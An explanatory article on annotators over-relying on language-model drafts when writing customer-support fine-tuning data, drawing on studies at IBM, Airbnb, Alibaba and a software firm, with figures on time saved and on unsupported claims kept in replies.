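# Annotator overreliance on LLM-drafted replies in customer-support fine-tuning data

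## How support training data is written, and where the model's draft comes in

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on examples of one task. A company that wants a model to answer its customers or employees can fine-tune it on example replies that stay true to the company's policies and manuals. Writing these replies from scratch takes a long time, so some projects have a language model draft each reply and an annotator (a person who writes, edits or judges examples for a dataset) correct it. Annotators sometimes trust the draft too much and leave in statements that the company's documents do not support. These statements then enter the training data as if a person had verified them. Researchers call this overreliance.

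Much of the older research on overreliance concerns medicine and aviation. The closest study of support data is IBM's *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025). It started from the case of a large multinational company whose human resources (HR) department wanted a model to take over some of the questions about leave, health insurance and similar matters that fill its staff's time.

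### One training example

A training example for this kind of support has three parts: a reference document (the company text the reply must be based on), the conversation up to the customer's latest question, and the reply the model should learn to give. The model receives the document and the conversation, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the target reply more likely. One conversation yields several examples because every reply in it can serve as a target.

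In the IBM material, an employee asks whether moving to a flexible work schedule will affect vacation. The target reply is yes, because employees on such schedules earn vacation according to their weekly hours and years of service. Another employee asks how many days of maternity leave she gets. In the agreed reply, the agent admits not knowing and refers her to her manager. Such replies are easy to leave out of a dataset. *MultiDoc2Dial* (2021), a public collection of 4,796 conversations about 488 documents, excluded unanswerable questions and left them for future work. Training a model only on answerable questions gives it no examples of an agent admitting that the document lacks the answer.

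For each turn, *MultiDoc2Dial* records the speaker's role, the type of move (such as a question or an answer), the text and the document span on which the turn is based. Anyone checking a reply can use the span to find the supporting passage.

Few companies can find such examples ready-made. *Machine Reading Comprehension for Answer Re-Ranking in Customer Support Chatbots* (2019) gives two reasons: companies keep their support conversations in closed internal systems, and different organisations' topics are mostly unrelated, so one firm's conversations are of little use to another. *NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) still found remarkably few public datasets that resemble real support conversations. A company launching a product has even less to draw on, because it has a manual but no customer questions yet. An internal HR desk may have answered the same questions for years, but its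 old emails and phone calls seldom link each answer to the policy page behind it, and they are full of employees' private matters.

### Two people, or one person and a model

In the older method, two people act out the conversation. One plays the customer and gets a scenario. In an example from Ashktorab and colleagues, the customer has children of different ages and wants to know about child-care benefits. The other person plays the support agent and bases their replies on the reference document.

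Ashktorab and colleagues call this slow and expensive, and an earlier project shows why. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) collected 10,042 conversations in which the agent had to follow an online shop's written policies. Candidates for the agent's role had to score at least 80% on a 20-question quiz, and only a fifth passed. The conversations were live, so a qualified agent and a customer had to be free at the same time, and waiting reduced people's pay. At first, only 18 of 80 active users found a partner. After the researchers redesigned the invitations and the waiting room, 72 of 83 did, with waits of under ten minutes.

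Dataset builders can avoid the pairing problem without a model. Gung and colleagues had some participants write both sides of a conversation alone, and *doc2dial* (2020) used crowd workers who wrote one turn at a time, playing both roles in some batches. These methods remove the wait for a partner, but people still have to write every reply.

In the draft-and-correct method the annotator plays the customer and the model plays the agent. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, describe a single turn in detail. Their project made conversations for testing models rather than for fine-tuning them, but the work on each turn is the same:

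1. The annotator writes a question as a customer would, for example a request for a financial planning course that does not require test scores.
2. The system searches a document collection, and the model writes a draft from the passages it finds. This combination of search and writing is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
3. The annotator reads the passages and marks each as relevant or irrelevant. If something seems to be missing, she searches again in her own words, including words she would expect in the answer, and attaches what she finds.
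4. If the set of passages has changed, she has the model write a new draft from it.
5. She edits the draft. She checks whether the passages support it, whether it omits anything they contain, whether it reads naturally, and whether it answers the question concisely.
6. She labels the turn, for instance as answerable or unanswerable, and asks the next question.

When the company supplies one document for the whole conversation, as in the IBM study, the annotator reads that document instead of searching. In both versions, the corrected reply becomes both a training target and part of the conversation from which the model writes its next draft, so an error the annotator misses in one turn can affect later drafts.

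Menini, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *First-AID*, built a tool in which the model can write a whole conversation for the annotator to revise, or can offer several candidates for each turn. In their trial with 50 fact-checkers and campaigners against hate speech, a dialogue took on average about 17 minutes to write by hand, 14 with a complete draft and 8 with candidates for each turn, though the dialogues differed in length.

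### What the draft saves

Composing a reply means finding the answer, deciding what to include and putting it into polite sentences. With a good draft, most of the writing is already done, and the annotator only has to change a word or cut a clause. A participant in the IBM study said, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch." The same participant also described checking the draft against the reference document, and having a draft does not shorten that work much.

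To check a draft properly, an annotator has to find the passage that supports each claim. Checking for omissions is harder because the annotator has to read the passages and notice what the draft lacks. RAGAPHENE, the tool that Rosenthal and colleagues used, helps a little by highlighting words that the draft and the passage share. This shows annotators where to look, but a draft can still take a figure from the document and attach it to the wrong benefit. *RAGAPHENE A RAG Annotation Platform with Human ENhancements and Edits* (Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 31 professional annotators who had drafts, search and highlighting. Most still needed more than 30 minutes on average to create one good conversation. They were writing deliberately difficult conversations, so ordinary support questions may go faster.

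Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the model's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In document-based support, both checking and doing require reading the document, which takes the most effort. A draft therefore greatly reduces the work of producing a plausible reply but only somewhat reduces the work of producing a verified one, and an annotator in a hurry can save time by not reading the document.

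### Unsupported and false

A reply is grounded, or faithful, when the reference document supports every claim in it. Unsupported content, often called hallucination, is any claim without that support, even if it is true. The definition goes back to research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the source article. Under this definition, a text can paraphrase the source or state anything a reader can infer from it.

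Whether an answer is faithful to a reference text is separate from whether it is true. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define a test for each. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it makes any claim the reference text does not support. It fails the factual-correctness test only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. They work through four cases, which an invented shop policy can illustrate. Suppose the policy gives customers 30 days to return shoes and does not mention postage.

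| Reply | Actual practice of the shop | Unsupported content? | False content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days. | 30 days | No | No |
| You have 60 days. | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| You have 30 days, and return postage is free. | Customers pay postage | Yes | Yes |
| You have 30 days, and return postage is free. | Postage is free | Yes | No |

The last two replies are identical. An annotator who has only the document cannot tell them apart, and does not need to under the faithfulness test, because the sentence about postage should be removed in both cases.

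Some tasks call for less strictness. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge if it is accurate. One of their models correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election, though the article did not mention the date. Yet in their study of 2020-era systems, more than 90% of the additions from outside the articles were wrong. Those articles were news, which a model's training data may cover extensively. The training data will usually contain nothing about one company's leave policy, so a correct addition there is mostly luck.

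Strictness has further benefits in support data. When company policy changes, somebody can trace a reply back to the altered paragraph only if the reply is grounded in it. A target reply that goes beyond its document also rewards the model for going beyond documents in general, even if the addition was correct, though experiments would have to show how strongly this affects the trained model. Valjakka and colleagues, who warn against the faithfulness test for open general-knowledge questions, accept it as the usual target in RAG and summarization.

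The strict test can reject a correct answer. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, so a model that answers 1998 is right about the world but unfaithful to the text. If a company's manual contains a similar error, a perfectly grounded reply repeats it, and the remedy is to correct the manual. Annotators also need to know which test they are applying. When Valjakka and colleagues had language models judge 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness, agreement with the people mostly improved once the instructions asked for correctness instead of support. Human annotators with vague guidelines could well split between the two tests.

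### Relying on a draft too much or too little

Overreliance means that an annotator keeps wrong or unsupported content from a draft. Underreliance means discarding a draft that was correct and grounded, which wastes the effort the draft should have saved. Both definitions adapt the usual ones for AI advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. The fit is imperfect because an annotator can keep part of a draft, even half a sentence, rather than accept or reject all of it.

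Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. An annotator may think poorly of the model and still approve its draft to save time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how 77 participants used their mouse and keyboard while working with a chatbot into which the researchers had planted plausible misinformation. Participants who relied on the chatbot least read the task carefully at the start and worked more on their own after verifying an answer, while those who relied on it heavily kept going back to its text.

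Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's suggestion without checking it independently. Ashktorab and colleagues treat the term as another name for overreliance, but Ibrahim and colleagues list it as one of several causes, which is clearer because it separates the tendency from the act. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced the tendency to how people divide their attention and found that they skip verification more often under mental load. Rosenthal and colleagues describe drafting document-based conversations as mentally demanding work. The bias can lead to errors of commission, in which the annotator accepts a wrong claim, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem, such as a deadline left out of the draft, because nothing in the machine's output pointed to it.

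### How long is short-term disability?

Ashktorab and colleagues illustrate the danger with a document about a large company's short-term disability benefits. An injured employee who has just applied asks how long short-term disability lasts. Three models, none of them fine-tuned, answered with the document in their prompt. Model A said 26 weeks within a one-year period and added that the employee's manager has to approve the application. Model B answered, "You get 13 weeks as an exemption due service." Model C said one month, renewable every four months.

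None of these answers matches the relevant part of the document, so all three are unsupported. A company should also expect drafts like these at the start, when it has no fine-tuning data and the only model available to write drafts has not yet been fine-tuned.

These unsupported answers are hard to catch because they are so relevant. The employee asked for a length of time, and each answer supplies one. An annotator can see this at a glance because the question and the draft are both short and appear together on the screen, but she has to check the document to see whether it supports the draft. She can't tell from the style either, because language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A quick check may not be enough, because an unsupported answer can reuse wording from the document that concerns something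 else. For example, a search for "13 weeks" could find a match that doesn't support the answer. Model A's answer contains two claims, and an annotator who corrects the 26 weeks may leave in the claim about the manager's approval.

The three answers contradict each other about the benefit, so comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. An annotator who receives a single draft can't make that comparison. Menini and colleagues' tool, which offers several candidates for a turn, might reveal some of these disagreements, though candidates from one model can also share the same mistake.

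## Suggested replies in live support: time saved and drafts reused for training

The best measurements of how much time drafts save come from live customer support, where company logs cover thousands of employees. A support agent who sees a draft while a customer waits can send it, edit it, or write something else, much as an annotator can. Unlike most annotators, the agent may know the policy by heart and may hear from the customer again if the answer was wrong.

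### Issues resolved per hour

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed each chat and offered draft replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had fine-tuned it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best-performing agents.

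The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because its two trainers could teach only a few people each week. Members of the same team therefore got it at different times, and the researchers used these gaps to estimate its effect:

y = δ + α + β·AI + γ·X + ε

Here y is the number of issues a support agent resolves per hour in a given month. δ covers whatever affected all agents that month, α covers lasting differences between agents, and X is the agent's time in the job. AI equals 1 once the agent has the assistant, so β is the assistant's effect, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

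The estimate for β was 0.30 issues per hour, a 15% gain on the starting average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and support agents also seem to have handled more of them at once, since chats per hour rose by about 15%. Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have inflated the estimate, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects in a small pilot where the company picked the users at random.

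The assistant helped new staff most. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year saw no gain. Agents with two months of experience and the assistant performed about as well as agents with six months and no assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, but the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have sent adequate drafts instead of working out better answers. On average, agents followed 38% of the drafts, counting near-copies, and the top performers increased their use as quickly as everyone else.

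Resolution is a reasonable test of advice about software, because a wrong instruction usually fails while the customer is still in the chat. It would be a weaker test for questions about leave or insurance, where an employee can end the chat satisfied with a wrong answer and discover the mistake months later.

### Smaller savings and quick acceptance at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller savings in a newer experiment at Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Many agents ignored its drafts, so the researchers also estimated the effect of using them. By that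 estimate, use cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6% and the length of the chat by 4.1%. Customers gave slightly better ratings, but returned with the same problem within three days as often as before.

Support agents at Alibaba could spend part of a chat contacting sellers or waiting for approvals, which drafted replies could not speed up. The drafts also did not change what the rules allowed agents to offer.

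The time saved also depends on what is measured. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Drafts made replies 22% faster, and the researchers estimated a 70.3% reduction in reply time for a hypothetical newcomer. Both figures describe the wait for each reply, which can shrink a lot without making the whole conversation much shorter.

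In Alibaba's logs, a support agent on an average day sent a draft unchanged in 21.9% of chats and an edited one in 7.0%. Over the four weeks, unchanged use grew while edited use stayed roughly level. Agents took an average of six to eight seconds to decide about a draft, depending on their performance group. That is long enough to compare two short lines with the customer's question, but hardly long enough to look anything up.

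Ni and colleagues also compared each suggested diagnosis with the category the support agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used the drafts in 22.8% of chats when the two matched and in 19.1% when they did not, so a mismatch deterred them only slightly. The 19.1% is not an error rate, because the researchers inferred the diagnosis from keywords and some of the mismatches were harmless phrases such as "How may I help you?"

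As in the older study, the best performers did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers returned. Ni and colleagues doubt that overreliance was the cause, because these people used the drafts less than half as often as the weakest performers. Judging by the logs, the more likely cause is that they spent time in other chats while customers waited.

### Timing people who write datasets

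In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers read Wikipedia passages, write questions about them and highlight the answers. In some versions of the task, a model proposed a question for the highlighted answer, and the worker could accept, change or discard it. When the model offered its most probable questions, the median time per example fell by 34.4%, from 57.2 seconds without help to 37.5. When the researchers instead selected questions for which a second model's answers were uncertain, the median rose to 63.1 seconds. Drafts can slow workers down if they take effort to understand or repair.

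The faster method did not noticeably damage the data. Models trained on the two datasets scored 85.7 and 85.5 on a standard question-answering test, although the model trained on data written with drafts did somewhat worse on deliberately difficult questions. Bartolo and colleagues had three other people check every example, and they removed the work of anyone whose examples were valid less than 80% of the time. Their result therefore supports combining drafts with separate checking, and the 37.5 seconds include only the writer's time.

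Two newer studies found similar or larger savings. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small trial of labelling opinions in text, model suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, but participants only had to judge short labels. *Editing with AI* (2025) is closer to support work because it timed doctors answering patients' questions. They took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to review and edit a draft, but they changed only 23.6% of the drafts. Some drafts needed factual correction, including one with the false claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery.

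Much of the time the doctors saved therefore came from answers they left unchanged. If those drafts were correct, that is the benefit a company wants. But timing can't distinguish a person who verified a draft from one who merely found it plausible if both took equally long. Skipping the document is faster than checking it, so a project that rewards speed alone will tend to reward overreliance.

### Four labels from each live case

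In the live-support studies above, drafts were mainly meant to help with the current chat. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that also uses drafts to collect training data. In the pilot, 40 human support agents answered customers in the United States through a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply. They labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day.

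The system uses RAG, with separate models to find passages in a collection of policies, guides, workflows and past cases, to rank them and to write. For each customer message, the support agent sees two drafts in random order, which may come from different models, and gives four kinds of annotation:

1. **Preference.** She chooses the better draft and records whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better.
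2. **Adoption.** She records whether she will use a draft in her reply, and explains the decision in her own words.
3. **Relevance of sources.** She rates the passages from which the model wrote.
4. **Missing knowledge.** She adds any policy or unwritten practice that she relied on but that the system did not find.

Each step took a median of roughly one to two minutes, so fully labelling a case could add around six minutes of work. Zhao and colleagues report that the participants were still about as productive as coworkers who did no labelling.

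The relevance and missing-knowledge labels train the models that find and rank passages. Preferences and adoption decisions train the model that writes, by a method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). For each pair of drafts, ORPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)] )

P is the probability the model gives to a reply, adjusted for length, and the odds are P/(1 − P). The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The term −log P(chosen) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which makes every part of the chosen draft more likely, including any unsupported clause. The comparison makes the model favour the chosen draft over the rejected one, but does little to discourage an error that appears in both.

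In Airbnb's older, offline process, annotators worked through logged and simulated conversations in spreadsheets, and updating the models took three months, compared with weeks using live labels.

### Better citations, and a filter that did much of the work

The table compares the existing system with versions trained on offline and live labels. The last two rows come from a separate test in which an LLM judge filtered out examples before training.

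| Version | Recall | Precision | Helpfulness | Citation | Response correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.634 | 0.357 | 0.658 | 0.097 | 0.851 |
| Offline labels | 0.670 | 0.394 | 0.691 | 0.112 | 0.868 |
| Live labels | 0.708 | 0.410 | 0.713 | 0.134 | 0.882 |
| Live labels, filter on | 0.708 | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.131 | 0.880 |
| Live labels, filter off | 0.670 | 0.394 | 0.696 | 0.112 | 0.880 |

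Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear among the 75 retrieved from a collection of about 10,000. Precision is the share of the top eight documents that are relevant. Helpfulness combines scores from a model trained on people's preferences with judgements by GPT-4. Support agents assess response correctness by checking whether a reply is accurate and follows policy.

The citation score compares the set of documents the model cites, M, with the set a person cites, H, by dividing the number in both by the number in either: |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|. If the model cites documents a and b and the person cites a, c and d, the score is 1/4. The rise from 0.097 to 0.134 is large in relative terms, but the overlap is still small. The score also doesn't measure whether the cited documents support the reply, since a model can cite the right policy and misstate it. Response correctness comes closer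 to measuring grounding, and it rose only from 0.851 to 0.882.

The version trained on live labels outperformed the one trained on offline labels on all five measures. Part of the improvement in the replies may come from better retrieval, because Zhao and colleagues retrained the retrieval and writing models together. They also tested every version on held-out cases from the live system, which gives the version trained on live labels an advantage.

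The filter uses a judge to find examples in which the reply departs from its instructions or the labels conflict with what the support agent did. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models, and 34.5% of those that experienced staff had supplied for the writing model. Unsupported content is only one possible reason for removal, so the 34.5% does not measure how much of it the staff let through.

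Filtering raised the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131 and recall from 0.670 to 0.708, but correctness stayed at 0.880. Perhaps the removed examples contained no more factual errors than the rest, or the judge missed the errors that matter for correctness. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Still, the writing model scored no worse on these measures when it trained on about two thirds of the data.

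Without the filter, live and offline labels have identical recall, precision and citation scores to three decimal places. This may be a coincidence or an error in the tables. If the figures are right, live labels had an advantage on these measures only with the filter.

### Choosing the better draft or being willing to send it

In a smaller comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested which labels are worth training on. The starting model scored 0.694 for helpfulness and 0.123 for citation. Training on drafts that people had marked as better or significantly better raised helpfulness to 0.766 but lowered citation to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that the support agent had also adopted, citation rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718.

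A likely reason is that preference is relative, so a person comparing two poor drafts can prefer the one that reads better. In the short-term disability example, an annotator could prefer "26 weeks" to "13 weeks" for its fuller explanation, though the document supports neither. A support agent deciding whether to adopt a draft must judge whether it is good enough to send to a customer, which gives the agent a reason to look at its content.

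Adoption filters out bad drafts only if people reject some of them. If someone always adopts the draft she prefers, her adoption label adds nothing to her preference label, and the data is equivalent to the preference-only version, which lowered the citation score.

### What "agreement" measures

Zhao and colleagues judge label quality by how well a support agent's labels agree with the reply she sent. Human experts and an LLM verifier check for conflicts between the two. For example, the agent may have preferred draft A but used draft B, or rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting herself. She may also have marked a policy as irrelevant while following it, or quoted a refund amount without attaching its source. A high score means few conflicts.

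Agreement was higher for live labels than for offline ones. It rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for preferences, from 0.721 to 0.775 for adoption, and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of sources. Some of this increase is expected because people who label a case while answering it know what they are about to send and why.

Agreement between a support agent's labels and her reply is weak evidence that the reply is grounded in policy. Suppose a shop allows returns for 30 days and a draft gives 60. An agent who doesn't check prefers this draft, adopts it, marks the returns policy as relevant and sends the reply. Her labels match her reply perfectly. A colleague who corrects the number may score no higher, and may score lower if she then forgets to record a source. An agent who accepts every draft without checking can earn an almost perfect score even if her miss rate (the share of faulty drafts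 whose fault remains after her review) is 100%.

The LLM verifier does not remove this weakness, because it checks for the same conflicts. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between human and LLM verifiers. Their eight published pairs of average scores, which cover four steps with immediate or delayed labelling, give a correlation of 0.90. A correlation between averages shows that the same steps are difficult for both kinds of verifier, but the two could still disagree about which individual cases contain a conflict.

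Agreement among annotators is also a flawed measure, because showing them the same suggestions can raise it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers gave people GPT-4's suggested labels for short quotations, and the overlap between the crowd's decisions and the model's labels rose by 40% or more. All five annotators agreed significantly more often when the interface pre-filled the suggestions. These labels were subjective judgements, but a shared draft could similarly lead several annotators to approve the same unsupported sentence in a support reply.

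Of Airbnb's four labels, only missing knowledge requires people to think beyond what the system showed them, and it was also the most sensitive to timing. In an experiment with about 2,000 cases, agreement on this label was 76.5% when support agents gave it during the case and 63.9% when they did so afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to the other three. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately and leaving the other labels until after the reply. This helps with omissions, but people who don't suspect that a claim is false have no reason to look for the policy that would refute it.

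### From accepted draft to new draft

When replies from live work become training data, an error can return in later drafts. The invented policy that gives 30 days for returns and does not mention postage shows how:

1. The model drafts, "You have 30 days, and return postage is free."
2. A busy support agent recognises the 30 days, adopts the draft and marks the policy as relevant.
3. Her labels agree with her reply. Unless the filter catches the claim about postage, the example enters the training data.
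4. Fine-tuning makes the whole reply more likely, including the free postage.
5. The retrained model makes the claim more often, perhaps in both of the drafts it offers. Comparing them no longer reveals a disagreement, and the next support agent may find the claim familiar.

One bad example among thousands will probably change little, but a model that fills the same policy gap the same way each time can supply many copies of the same error. Airbnb's document collection also includes past cases, so a reply with a false claim could be retrieved later as a source for that claim. An error could also persist through the data for retraining the writing model, half of which comes from earlier rounds, or through the helpfulness score, part of which comes from a model trained on people's preferences. Zhao and colleagues do not report that any of this happened.

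Corrections also enter the training data, so even imperfect checking can improve the model. In a hypothetical batch of 100 drafts, 10 contain an obvious fault and 10 others a subtle one. People miss 10% of the obvious faults and 90% of the subtle ones, so 1 obvious and 9 subtle faults remain after checking. If the retrained model makes faults at the rate found in its training data, its next 100 drafts contain 10 faults instead of 20. But people now miss about 8 of the 10, so the miss rate has risen from 50% to 82% although nobody has become less careful. Most of the remaining faults are ones people tend to miss, so further rounds of the same checking remove them slowly. Real models need not follow this arithmetic, but it shows how the total number of errors can fall while the errors people accept persist. Removing those takes a different kind of check, such as an automatic comparison of each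 claim with the document.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised a similar concern about the software company, where the top performers' conversations served as training data for the assistant. If top performers rely too much on drafts, later versions learn from fewer original solutions. They found no decline during their study, since people who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as earlier users. At Airbnb, response correctness rose after retraining, so the corrections seem to have outweighed the accepted errors, at least among those reviewers could recognise. Zhao and colleagues caution that their pilot was too short to show how labelling habits change over time.

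## An experiment with 34 annotators and eight HR questions

Ashktorab and colleagues established beforehand which drafts contained unsupported statements. Nobody had done this in the live-support studies, so those studies could not show how often people leave such statements in. The experiment gave 34 IBM employees eight HR questions each, with sound drafts for four and faulty drafts for the other four, and scored the 272 finished replies against agreed answers. The participants kept text from about 13% of the faulty drafts, and 12 of the 34 did so at least once.

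Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues (2023) reported an earlier version of the experiment, with 11 participants and the same eight questions, in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Text Generation*. The two versions have identical averages for several survey questions, which suggests that their data overlap and that the earlier results are not an independent replication.

### How the experiment worked

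The questions came from two-person practice conversations about real HR documents. The researchers cut each conversation off at a customer's question and had a model write the next reply. They used Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022, and a version of it fine-tuned for document-based dialogue, but do not say which model wrote which draft.

Two of the researchers went through 302 conversations and chose eight, four with faulty drafts and four with sound ones. The faulty drafts concerned maternity leave, hotels on personal trips, partial days off, and health benefits for a retiree who takes a new job. The sound ones concerned a reimbursement form, mental health care, air travel, and vacation. The researchers particularly wanted faulty drafts that, like the answers about short-term disability, closely matched the question but had no support in the document.

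For each question, participants saw the conversation, the reference document, a draft with a copy button, and a box for the final reply. The documents averaged 555 words, so reading one took perhaps two or three minutes. Participants were told to write a reply that was faithful to the document and the conversation, and warned that the AI might be wrong. The session, including a final survey, was meant to take 30 minutes. Half of the tasks also included one of three cognitive forcing functions (steps meant to make people think before accepting a draft), but these did not significantly reduce the harm from faulty drafts.

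The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth and through the company's chat channels, including some about HR. About a quarter worked in HR. The others included managers, software engineers, consultants and designers.

### Six yes-or-no questions

Three of the researchers independently wrote a reply to each question, then compared their versions and settled the differences to produce a gold response (an agreed correct reply). The team wrote a rubric with advice from an expert who collected HR training data. It had six yes-or-no questions, two each on faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Each favourable answer apparently earned one point, for a maximum of six.

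The hotel question shows how the rubric works. The draft told the employee that they could use the corporate credit card for a personal trip. According to the document, employees book such trips directly with the hotel or through the company's travel system, and pay with their own card. The table gives one plausible scoring of three possible replies. The first copies the draft, the second copies it and adds the correct rule, and the third tells the employee to pay with a personal card but leaves out how to book.

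| Question about the reply | Favourable answer | Draft copied | Draft plus correct rule | Correct but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain information from the document? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain information from outside the document? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it accurate compared with the gold response? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does it address the customer's question? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
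| Does it contain everything in the gold response? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is it missing key information? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Points** | | **1** | **4** | **4** |

The second reply contradicts itself and the third is merely too short, yet both earn four points. The two completeness questions are nearly the same, so a reply can lose two points for one omission. No question directly penalises irrelevant text. The average score on this rubric is therefore a poor measure of how much unsupported content a set of replies contains, and a company that adopts the rubric should report the answer to the second question separately.

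Four of the researchers divided up the replies and scored them, and another checked the results for consistency. They discussed any answer marked "I don't know". The scoring sheet hid the experimental condition, but it showed the draft and the gold response next to each reply, so the scorers could easily tell whether a draft was faulty. Ashktorab and colleagues report no measure of agreement between scorers.

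### Lower scores with faulty drafts

| | Faulty draft | Sound draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 6 | 4.34 | 5.77 |
| Replies that used the draft | 13% | 92% |
| Approximate number of replies | 18 of 136 | 125 of 136 |

To estimate the effect on quality, Ashktorab and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

score = average + faulty draft + forcing functions + person + ε

The term for the person accounts for participants who wrote better or worse replies throughout, and ε is again the unexplained remainder. A faulty draft lowered the score by an estimated 1.43 points. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.8 points for this loss, so chance differences between individual replies are unlikely to explain it.

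The figures for use suggest that people could tell good drafts from bad ones most of the time, but the gap between 13% and 92% is probably too wide because of how the scorers measured use. They judged whether any part of the draft, even a phrase or an idea, appeared in the final reply. A participant who ignores a sound draft and answers correctly from the document will produce something similar. For the vacation question, the draft and the gold response give the same rule in almost the same words, so a scorer could hardly tell whether a participant took the rule from the draft or the document. Faulty drafts cause less of this confusion, since few people would invent the same wrong answer independently.

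The 13% is this experiment's closest equivalent to a miss rate. If a company had 1,000 faulty drafts and its annotators did as well as these participants, about 130 faulty replies would enter the training data.

### Five ways to keep a wrong answer

Ashktorab and colleagues sorted the replies that used a faulty draft into five types and illustrated them with the hotel question. The examples below are slightly reworded.

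| What the participant did | Resulting reply |
|---|---|
| Copied the draft exactly | Yes, of course you may use the corporate card! |
| Copied it with a small edit | Yes, of course you may use the corporate card that you were given. |
| Copied it and removed something | Yes, you may use the corporate card. |
| Copied it and added the correct answer | Yes, of course you may use the corporate card! You can book with the hotel or through our travel system, using your personal card. |
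| Copied it and added other text from the document | Yes, of course you may use the corporate card! Please also read all the travel policies. |

Four of the five participants changed the draft, but none removed the false permission. One took out "of course", which made the reply less chatty but didn't correct the error. A project that counts edits as a sign of careful work would credit all four. The reminder to read the travel policies may even do harm, because it makes the reply look as if someone had checked them.

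The participant who added the correct answer had evidently found the right passage, since the addition follows the document, but did not delete the incorrect sentence. The finished reply permits the corporate card in one sentence and requires a personal card in the next, and an employee who stops reading after the first sentence will use the wrong card.

The writer of the mixed hotel reply kept the wrong answer and added the right one, so the reply neither plainly accepts the bad advice nor plainly rejects it. A check that looks only for the correct answer would approve it. To catch the contradiction, a reviewer has to compare every claim in the reply with the document. In their 2023 version, Ashktorab and colleagues suggest a warning when a reply contradicts itself, but they did not test one in the experiment.

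It is unclear why someone would keep a sentence they had just found to be wrong. The task invited people to improve the draft, and some may have taken this to mean adding to it. Others may have read the document only to find something to add, without going back to the draft.

The 2025 paper describes appending as frequent but gives no counts for the five types. Participants used faulty drafts only about 18 times, so there can't have been more than a handful or so of contradictory replies. These replies show that the behaviour exists, but it would take a larger study to measure how common it is.

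### What the copy button missed

The software logged each press of the copy button, which would be an easy way to measure reliance if it worked. The researchers compared this log with the scorers' judgements.

| | Copy button pressed | Copy button not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers found draft text in the reply | 97 | 45 |
| Scorers found no draft text in the reply | 10 | 120 |

Of the 142 replies that used a draft, 45 (32%) had no copy event in the log. In another 10 cases, the participant pressed the button but kept nothing recognisable of the draft.

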